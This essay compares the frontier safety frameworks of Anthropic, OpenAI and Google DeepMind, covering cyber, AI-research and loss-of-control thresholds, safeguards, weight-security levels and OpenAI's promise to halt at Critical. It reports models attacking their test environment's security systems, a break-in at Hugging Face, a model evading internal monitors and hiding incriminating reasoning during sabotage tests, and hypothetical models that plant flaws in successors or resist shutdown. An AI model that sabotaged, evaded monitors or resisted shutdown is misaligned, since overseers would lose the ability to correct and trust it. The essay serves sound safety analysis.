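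Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Anthropic's new table of thresholds had no row for cyberattacks, and none of the four later updates added one. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, two thresholds are related to cyberattacks. The threshold for misaligned systems could apply to a model that used hacking to sabotage its developer, but it does not cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital. The threshold for automated research lists weapons development as an example of a sensitive field, but Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research.

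The policy does not explain the omission, though there are reasonable arguments for it. A company can patch its software once someone finds a flaw, and a model can help it find flaws before attackers do. Google DeepMind argues against very costly theft protection for cyber-capable models partly because of this potential for automated defence. ailabwatch criticised OpenAI's cyber thresholds but considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers. Small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company could then withdraw the model.

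Anthropic's general definition of catastrophic risk may also play a part. A cyberattack that caused $300 billion in damage without killing anyone would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework but would not clearly meet Anthropic's definition.

The arguments are weaker for attacks on critical infrastructure. Many power stations, hospitals and factories run old software that their owners can't update quickly, so attackers may have months to use a flaw after defenders learn of it. Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop attackers from using exploits it has already written, and is impossible if someone has stolen the weights. These objections make it harder to argue that cyberattacks can never be catastrophic enough for Anthropic's policy, though they don't prove that Anthropic needs a threshold with OpenAI's wording.

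### How Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to a model with strong cyber capabilities even though it had no threshold requiring this. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which has a strong ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Instead of releasing it to the general public, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before models with similar skills became widely available.

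Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had not required it to restrict Mythos Preview. This is consistent with the policy's text, which had no cyber threshold. Version 3.1, in force since 2 April, did make clear that Anthropic could take precautions, such as pausing development, whenever it saw fit. The restriction resembled the limited access that version 2.2, by then no longer in force, had suggested for models with advanced cyber skills.

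Acting on judgement let Anthropic respond to what Mythos Preview did without first deciding whether it fitted a definition. Anthropic restricted the model almost five months before OpenAI designated its first Critical model. But nobody outside the company can check such a decision against a written rule. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking any cyber threshold, and the RSP contains no test that a future model must pass before the company can release it more widely.

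OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after its Critical designation, having concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. The company initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. Astra had the highest formal cyber label, yet it was released more widely than a model with no cyber label, which had gone only to selected organisations.

This contrast does not show which model was more dangerous. Anthropic may have been less confident in its safeguards at the time, or may have wanted to give defenders a longer head start. OpenAI may have had better protection ready by September, or may have been willing to accept more risk.

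### Comparing models by their cyber labels

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a Claude model gets no formal cyber label, however capable it is. The same would have been true of Astra if Anthropic had trained it. If Google DeepMind had trained Astra, it might well have reached "Cyber uplift level 1", but a much less capable model could receive the same label.

A Critical label is likewise limited evidence about competitors, because it means only that OpenAI tested its own model and judged that it met OpenAI's own definition. To learn how Claude or Gemini compares, someone would have to give all the models the same tasks under the same conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute does with models from several companies.

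OpenAI's labels describe what a model is able to do, not what the public can do with it. OpenAI's published exploit test results for Astra come from a version with special access for defenders, and the ordinary version refuses many of the requests involved. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra, which is rated Critical, refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High, refused 59%. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore get less help from Astra than from Sol, at least with requests like those in the test.

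The label does not describe a model's inclinations either. After the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI simulated similar conditions. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol has less dangerous skills than Astra and a lower rating, but when run without its usual safeguards, it tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

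## Do the thresholds for automated AI research and loss of control match?

The thresholds for automated AI research overlap but do not match. All three companies watch for models that greatly speed up AI development and for models that could do the research themselves. Only Anthropic and OpenAI quantify the speed-up, and OpenAI's number is much higher. The companies agree even less about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators can't correct them.

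All three companies list automated AI research because faster progress could bring the other dangers sooner. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them, and that people could lose control of the system as a result.

### Speeding up research and replacing researchers

The table separates the thresholds into two kinds of achievement, faster progress and a model that can do researchers' work.

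| Threshold | Pace of progress | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Fully automates the work of large, top-tier teams |
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
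| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Substantially faster than "historical rates" | Not required |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Not required | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |

Either the superhuman scientist or the faster pace of progress is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI calls the scientist a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one, because a company can confirm a change of pace only after months of progress.

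The automation thresholds set different standards. A model that matched Google's researchers at the same cost would reach Google DeepMind's automation level without being superhuman. A superhuman model that cost ten times as much as the people it replaced could be Critical at OpenAI but would not reach Google DeepMind's level. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It most naturally means every team, but on a looser reading, a model that could replace just one team might qualify.

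OpenAI's High level used to have a rough counterpart at Anthropic. In March 2025, Anthropic divided its research threshold into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. That is less demanding than imitating a mid-career engineer, as OpenAI's High level requires, but both levels marked an early stage of automation. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the two levels with a single threshold, although Anthropic wrote that it might make sense to add earlier ones.

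### How far apart the numbers are

Suppose the pace of progress was constant throughout 2018–2024 and an AI model then tripled it. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling, but the speed-up alone would not make it Critical at OpenAI, whose threshold is a fivefold increase.

The two companies use different baselines, however, so the gap depends on how the pace of progress in 2024 compared with the average pace in 2018–2024. If *k* is the 2024 pace divided by that average, Anthropic's threshold is 2 times the average and OpenAI's is 5 × *k* times the average. OpenAI's threshold is therefore 2.5 × *k* times as high as Anthropic's.

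OpenAI's example is a new generation arriving in four weeks, which implies that the same improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. The table shows the results if 2024 was an average year (*k* = 1) and if progress that year was 1.5 times as fast as the average (*k* = 1.5). The second value is an assumption, chosen to show how the baseline affects the results.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
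| Anthropic's threshold, compared with the 2018–2024 average | 2 times | 2 times |
| OpenAI's threshold, compared with the 2018–2024 average | 5 times | 7.5 times |
| Anthropic's threshold, compared with 2024 | 2 times | 1.33 times |
| OpenAI's threshold, compared with 2024 | 5 times | 5 times |
| OpenAI's threshold divided by Anthropic's | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Time per generation at Anthropic's threshold | 10 weeks | 15 weeks |
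| Time per generation at OpenAI's threshold | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

If 2024 was a fast year, Anthropic's threshold is only a third above the pace OpenAI uses as its starting point. The two thresholds would be equal only if *k* were 0.4, which would make 2024 an exceptionally slow year.

OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for "several months", which Anthropic does not, but this does little to reduce the difference between the thresholds. With *k* = 1, three months at OpenAI's Critical pace of five times the normal rate produce 15 months of progress. Nine more months at the normal rate bring the total to 24 months of progress in one year, which is exactly Anthropic's threshold. A company could progress at twice the normal rate for years without reaching OpenAI's threshold.

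Google DeepMind's acceleration level can't be placed in the table, because the company does not define "substantially" or specify which years count as historical. A threefold speed-up would surely qualify, but a 20% speed-up might not.

### Why faster researchers are not enough

Anthropic's original wording could have meant that a model doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which aggregate capabilities improve.

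The second kind of doubling is much easier. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to researchers' own work and the other half to waiting for training runs. If the researchers become twice as fast, the total time falls by a quarter and progress becomes 1.33 times as fast. If they become 12 times as fast, progress is still only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), or about 1.85 times as fast.

OpenAI's High level is closer to the productivity reading because it concerns the help that each researcher receives. It is therefore probably lower than Anthropic's threshold, though no exact comparison is possible. A company could give every researcher an excellent assistant and still have its progress limited by the supply of computer chips.

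### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up from AI rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a later card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7 times.

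The most detailed outside evidence is from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the work took 11 weeks. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

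METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Human researchers were still in charge and used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

The estimate of 1.9 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's threshold of 2 because the two use different baselines. Anthropic's is the average rate of progress in 2018–2024, while METR's comparison period, according to thezvi, ran from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in METR's period matched the 2018–2024 average, the estimate is also 1.9 on Anthropic's scale, and its interval includes the threshold. If progress was already one and a half times as fast as that average, the estimate becomes 2.85, with an interval of 2.25 to 4.2, entirely above the threshold. The choice of baseline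 can therefore matter more than the uncertainty in the benchmark scores.

The result also depends on how much of the speed-up has to come from AI. METR attributes a majority of it to AI. If that majority is 60%, then with the lower baseline, AI accounts for 0.54 of the extra 0.9, and the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.5 times. If only this part counts, Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

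Anthropic's position changed within days. Zinner reports that the company wrote in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It made its 10 November declaration, which was based on expected models, in a second amendment.

Judging a threshold by models that do not exist yet is unusual, but it makes sense for a threshold about the pace of progress. If models are helping to build better models, the company may cross the threshold before it has finished testing whether it has. The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast against test results, because there are none yet.

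METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because faster research is a reason to expect danger sooner, but is not itself a catastrophe.

### An automated intern without a High rating

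By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, concluded that the company's flagship model did not reach High in AI self-improvement. Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI used five tests:

- In a debugging test, Astra had to find and fix 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days.
- In a hardware test, it wrote and sped up low-level code for OpenAI's own chips.
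- In a small training test, it had one advanced chip and tried to make a language model train faster.
- In a further training test, it had five hours to improve an existing open-source model.
- In the last test, it worked on 72 problems of the kind found in machine learning competitions.

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 faults. This was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below the threshold at which OpenAI would suspect High capability. OpenAI did not publish that threshold. It cautioned that success in the small training test did not show that Astra could design and run the training of a frontier model.

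These tests are only indirect evidence about the High level. OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on every researcher in the company, compared with 2024, but none of the five tests measures how much more those researchers get done. Astra could fix most of the faults and still give little help to a researcher who mainly struggles to decide which experiment to run. It could also save thousands of people an hour a day despite failing some of the tests.

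Three days after the system card, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

The two announcements are consistent if an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, which fits that reading. But a system that can do several days of skilled work can't be far below High. OpenAI has not explained how much more its intern would have to do to reach High, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is.

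Google DeepMind's evidence is older. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research either. That finding can't show how much the company's newer models speed up its work.

### Anthropic's progress under the other companies' thresholds

METR's findings describe Anthropic's research in enough detail to apply the other companies' definitions to it and roughly compare the thresholds. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls and interviews that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

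| Threshold | Would Anthropic's research in October 2026 have crossed it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Borderline on METR's estimate |
| OpenAI, High | Probably, if the staff's estimates are even roughly right |
| OpenAI, Critical | No, because the speed-up was well below fivefold and people still led the research |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Probably, if a doubling counts as substantial |
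| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | No, because the models could not replace whole teams |

The answer for High is the least certain. People struggle to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and they may count work they would never have done by hand. But a mid-career assistant would hardly make anyone 12 times as productive, so the true gain could be much smaller than the staff believed and still meet the threshold.

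OpenAI did not rate Astra High. If it would have rated Anthropic's internal models High, one reason may be that Anthropic was ahead in this field. Another may be that METR's evidence includes models completed after Astra's release. The methods could also explain the difference, since OpenAI relied on fixed-task tests and METR on trends and staff reports. OpenAI might find that Astra was High if it polled its own researchers in the same way.

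### Why each company can measure only its own research

A company can test a competitor's public model for knowledge of biology or skill at hacking, but it can't test how much the model speeds up the competitor's research, because that depends on the competitor's staff, computers, unpublished methods and internal models.

The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. METR's data included several of these, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

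The definitions also use each company's own staff as the reference point, and OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into how researchers work, rather than from a single model. A competitor that obtained only the model would therefore lack part of what produced the speed-up.

Even a company itself can't observe how fast its research would have gone without AI. Researchers must estimate this from past trends, experiments and interviews, and the estimates can differ. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them.

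Outside review helps, but redactions limit it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but it means that companies have the most reason to withhold the evidence that is most useful for comparing them.

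OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains that the company published one measure of its progress, the change in its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. They also miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the values with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

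This is a practical problem for Anthropic's promises about competitors with "highly capable" models. Anthropic needed months of internal data and a forecast to decide that it had met its own research threshold, and it has far less information about its competitors.

### Three approaches to loss of control

Research automation and loss of control are connected because a model that helps build its successors could also interfere with them. Anthropic has separated the two risks, while Google DeepMind has grouped them together. Anthropic's older policy required a written case about misalignment risk for a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic gave sabotage its own threshold. Two months later, Google DeepMind moved misalignment from a separate exploratory domain into the same domain as AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* suggests that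 it did so because the two risks arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to a model that holds a trusted position and has a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what it is doing. The model crosses the threshold if it could plausibly use these advantages to make a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a way that people could not reverse. For example, a model that writes code for an AI company could plant a hidden flaw in its successor or tamper with evidence about the successor's safety. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments.

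Google DeepMind's tracked capability level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness depends only on a model's ability to undermine human control, not on its position. Both critical capability levels (CCLs) in the same domain are about AI research. A model that was very good at deceiving people but poor at AI research could therefore never reach a CCL in this domain. Google DeepMind might reply that a model able to cause a catastrophe on its own would probably be good at research too, but its framework does not include that argument.

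OpenAI has no threshold for loss of control. Version 2 of its framework split up the original category for model autonomy. Self-improvement kept its High and Critical levels, while long-range autonomy and self-replication became Research Categories because OpenAI did not think it understood these dangers well enough to set thresholds. OpenAI also studies sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards. Some of these abilities bring extra requirements if a model is High or Critical in another field. For example, a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in cybersecurity requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.

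Three invented models show how little the approaches overlap.

| Invented model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good at hiding its actions, but people use it only for trivial work | Not crossed, because it lacks a trusted position | No threshold | Probably at the TCL |
| Writes most of its developer's code and can conceal some of what it does, though basic monitoring usually catches it | Possibly crossed | No threshold | Possibly below the TCL |
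| Openly copies itself to rented servers, resists shutdown and pays its costs through fraud | Not crossed, unless it also has a trusted position | No threshold yet, but OpenAI would consider creating one | Possibly below the TCL, because it does not hide |

The companies also differ on whether a model has to be inclined to misbehave. Anthropic asks what a model could do if it were directed towards sabotage. Google DeepMind's TCL likewise depends on what the model can do, and the company considers the model's inclinations afterwards, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards require both the ability and the propensity.

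This matters for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

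Astra thus seems more able to escape oversight than Sol but less prone to misbehave. Under Google DeepMind's framework, that ability alone could be enough for Astra to reach the TCL. Anthropic would also have to consider how much its staff relied on the model and what the model could access. OpenAI's framework has no rating for loss of control.

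## Does the same level of danger lead to the same safeguards?

The three companies prescribe broadly similar safeguards for a model that could help beginners make a known kind of weapon. Their responses differ for more dangerous abilities. If a model could help create a new biological weapon, for example, OpenAI has promised to stop developing it until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends no more protection against theft for such a model than for one that helps with known weapons.

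### Barriers to misuse

ASL-3 has two halves: a deployment standard, which limits what people can do with a model, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights. Anthropic described both in detail in version 2.2 of its policy, the version in force when it first applied ASL-3 to a model. To meet the deployment standard, it had to:

- map the ways in which someone could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe;
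- build several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses;
- use red teams (testers who play the part of attackers) to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently;
- find and fix jailbreaks quickly;
- decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is working, and keep checking it;
- set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards;
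- document how the model would meet the same criteria when a partner company runs it.

In version 3.0, Anthropic lists the protections more concretely and promises to keep them at least as robust. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

At High, OpenAI must support at least one of three claims for every plausible way a malicious user could cause severe harm, rather than apply a fixed list of misuse safeguards. The claims are that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, and that only trustworthy people have access. A model that answers dangerous biology questions freely could therefore pass if OpenAI gave it only to vetted laboratories.

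When a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), Google DeepMind requires a safety case but no particular safeguards. The possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, verifying users' identities and patching jailbreaks, and are much the same as at the other companies.

None of the companies says exactly how well these tools have to work. Anthropic deliberately left the number of testing hours and the pass mark out of its red-teaming requirement. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind has to reduce it to an acceptable level. If ten experts worked for a month and found one jailbreak that got useful answers to a third of their questions, each company could reasonably pass or fail the model.

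The difference is clearer for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic wrote that such a model might be unable to pass the ASL-3 red-teaming tests, because users could easily retrain it to remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind allows open release even of a model that has reached a CCL, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks and that the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable.

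A single label can also call for different safeguards in different domains, as the table shows.

| Threshold | Against misuse | Against theft of the weights | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Before external release | High security controls | Not listed |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Before external release | High security controls | Before large-scale internal use |
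| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | Not listed | High security controls | Not listed |
| Anthropic, known weapons (version 2.2) | ASL-3 deployment standard | ASL-3 security standard | Not listed |
| Anthropic, entry-level AI research (version 2.2) | Not listed | ASL-3 security standard | A written case that the risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, misuse CCLs | Before external release | Security level 2+ | Not listed |
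| Google DeepMind, AI research CCLs | Before external release and high-risk internal use | Security level 3 or 4 | Before external release and high-risk internal use |

A High rating in cybersecurity leads to all three kinds of protection, while a High rating in AI self-improvement leads only to security controls, unless the model also has long-range autonomy. Even if every company used "High" for the same abilities, readers could not tell from the label alone what protection a model has.

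### When the safeguards have to be ready

A model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the timing of safeguards matters as much as their content. OpenAI's misuse safeguards at High and Google DeepMind's at its misuse CCLs apply only to external releases. Google DeepMind's employees can use a model at the weapons or cyber CCL without these safeguards, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by insiders. Anthropic's deployment standard covered its own employees as well as its customers.

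The break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol, whose High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that does not clearly cover tests like the one that led to the break-in. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI already had the necessary protection, but the High rating did not clearly require it to use that protection in testing.

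Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the strictest rules for a company whose safeguards were not ready. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were also inadequate, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest of these measures. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional pause, and Anthropic now commits to delays only in certain competitive situations.

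At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Responsibility is less clear at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Protection against theft on RAND's scale

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published five security levels for model weights, which are the nearest thing to a shared scale for any of these safeguards. Each level describes the attackers that a developer can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers, and SL5 covers their highest-priority operations.

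Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its CCLs. Until April 2026 it recommended SL2 for the misuse CCLs, but version 3.1 raised this to "Security Level 2+", which is not on RAND's scale. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2, such as background checks for employees with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team, and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

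Google DeepMind's level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen data centre security. The company follows RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, which RAND did not consider a complete standard. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 and have quite different controls.

Anthropic does not give ASL-3 a RAND level, but it lists the attackers that the security standard has to withstand. They include organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who do not target Anthropic specifically. The list leaves out state programmes that do target the company, about ten unusually capable non-state groups, and employees with direct access to the weights. ASL-3 resembles SL3 in covering organised cybercrime, but falls short of it because it excludes those employees.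 ASL-3 security therefore seems to lie between SL2 and SL3, close to Google DeepMind's 2+.

OpenAI can't be placed on the scale because its High standard lists controls without naming the attackers they should stop. The controls include several layers of defence, strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular independent audits. These are sensible, but their strength depends on how OpenAI applies them and who is attacking. Multi-factor authentication, for example, can stop a criminal with a stolen password but not a bribed employee who is allowed to log in. ailabwatch concluded that it is "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these".

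One advantage of a list of controls is that an auditor can check whether each control exists. It is much harder to prove that a company could withstand a cybercrime syndicate before one has tried to steal from it.

The table compares the protection against theft for four abilities. Anthropic's entries come from version 3.0 of its policy.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
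|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps beginners make known weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | High controls | Level 2+ |
| Helps create new weapons | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 | Halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Level 2+ |
| Doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious research projects on security | Roughly SL4 | High controls, if the model reaches High | Level 3, if a doubling counts as substantial |
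| Fully automates AI research | Ambitious research projects on security | Roughly SL4 | Halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Level 4 |

The companies agree most at the two ends of the table. For known weapons, ASL-3 and level 2+ are meant to protect against similar attackers. For fully automated research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend about SL4, though neither promises to reach it unilaterally.

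The recommended security levels differ greatly. Google DeepMind recommends 2+ for all weapons because its threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources, and it does not expect them to be especially skilled at stealing models. This is reasonable if those actors are the only danger, but a model that can help design a new pandemic might also attract a hostile state, which could easily defeat 2+. Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 accounts for such attackers.

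Anthropic's own plan is stricter than its recommendation for known weapons but weaker for everything else in the table. This difference has mattered since November 2026, when the company declared that it had met its AI research threshold. At that threshold, version 3.0 recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised to complete research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, but not to have that protection in place. It also promised to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically assess its models' alignment.

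### OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical

For models that reach Critical in any domain, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strongest consequence in any of the three current frameworks, and Astra was the first test of the promise. Google DeepMind would require a safety case and level 2+ security for a model at its cyber CCL, but not a halt.

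| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then resumed smaller-scale work |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, and many Astra tasks paused until it could move them to more secure systems |
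| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release |

OpenAI greatly slowed its work on Astra but did not announce a complete halt. Smaller training runs and tests that met the new requirements continued throughout August. The large run resumed four days before Astra received its Critical label.

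OpenAI did specify new safeguards during this period. It required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and more barriers between risky work and the internet. It also monitored every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted staff, who had to pause the work unless they confirmed within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

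Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. On the lenient reading, the duty to halt begins when OpenAI formally designates a model Critical. OpenAI had specified and introduced its new safeguards by 1 September, so it had no remaining reason to halt. It had also done more than the text required by restricting Astra while still unsure.

On the strict reading, the duty begins when a model has the capability. Astra already had the capability before the day of the announcement, so OpenAI probably continued to develop a Critical model for some of August. OpenAI also published the new safeguards in blog posts, without saying that they were the Critical standard its framework still lacks.

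The lenient reading fits the wording of OpenAI's rules, under which most obligations begin with a formal finding. But it leaves the promise with little force, because OpenAI decides when to make the finding and can prepare its safeguards first. A Critical designation therefore need not stop anything, though this order of events may be perfectly safe.

Press reports differed on what caused the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as required by the Preparedness Framework, which suggests that the framework worked. Fortune attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in. Both can be right, because they describe different measures. OpenAI would presumably have paused training after the break-in even if Astra had been bad at hacking, so the pause is poor evidence that the Critical threshold has any effect. The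 restrictions of 7 August are better evidence, since they followed directly from Astra's test results.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) was more critical, and took the changes as an admission that OpenAI's safety rulebook was out of date. OpenAI's own posts partly support this. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that the framework had already guided it through other increases in capability, but eleven days later it called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The framework did tell OpenAI when to become cautious, but the company had to work out most of the precautions as it went along.

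The Critical label has also led to different kinds of release. OpenAI released Astra widely but, according to CNA, initially gave GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. The framework permits both approaches because it lets OpenAI rely on either a model's refusals or the trustworthiness of its users. OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. In November, OpenAI wrote that the responsible way to train frontier models was without live internet access.

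### Rules that depend on competitors

All three companies let their rivals' actions affect their own safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements in response to another developer's poorly protected High or Critical model, but it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

When OpenAI introduced this rule, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rule could allow that, but Fortune's summary leaves out the conditions. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient in themselves and did not invoke the rule.

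The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may not stop a gradual decline. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI scored 8, one rival 6 and another 2. If the rival that scored 2 released a Critical model, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards to just above 2 without breaking this condition. The limit on overall risk might still prevent this, but that limit is easier to meet once the rival's model has already made the world more dangerous.

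Google DeepMind gives itself more freedom. If a competitor's public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can conclude that its own release adds little risk. It can also accept less protection against theft if public models with weaker security have similar abilities. It does not have to announce that it has relied on a competitor's behaviour, or remain more careful than that competitor. For the AI research CCLs, it does not list competitors' models among the factors that can justify a release, though it can still take those models' security into account.

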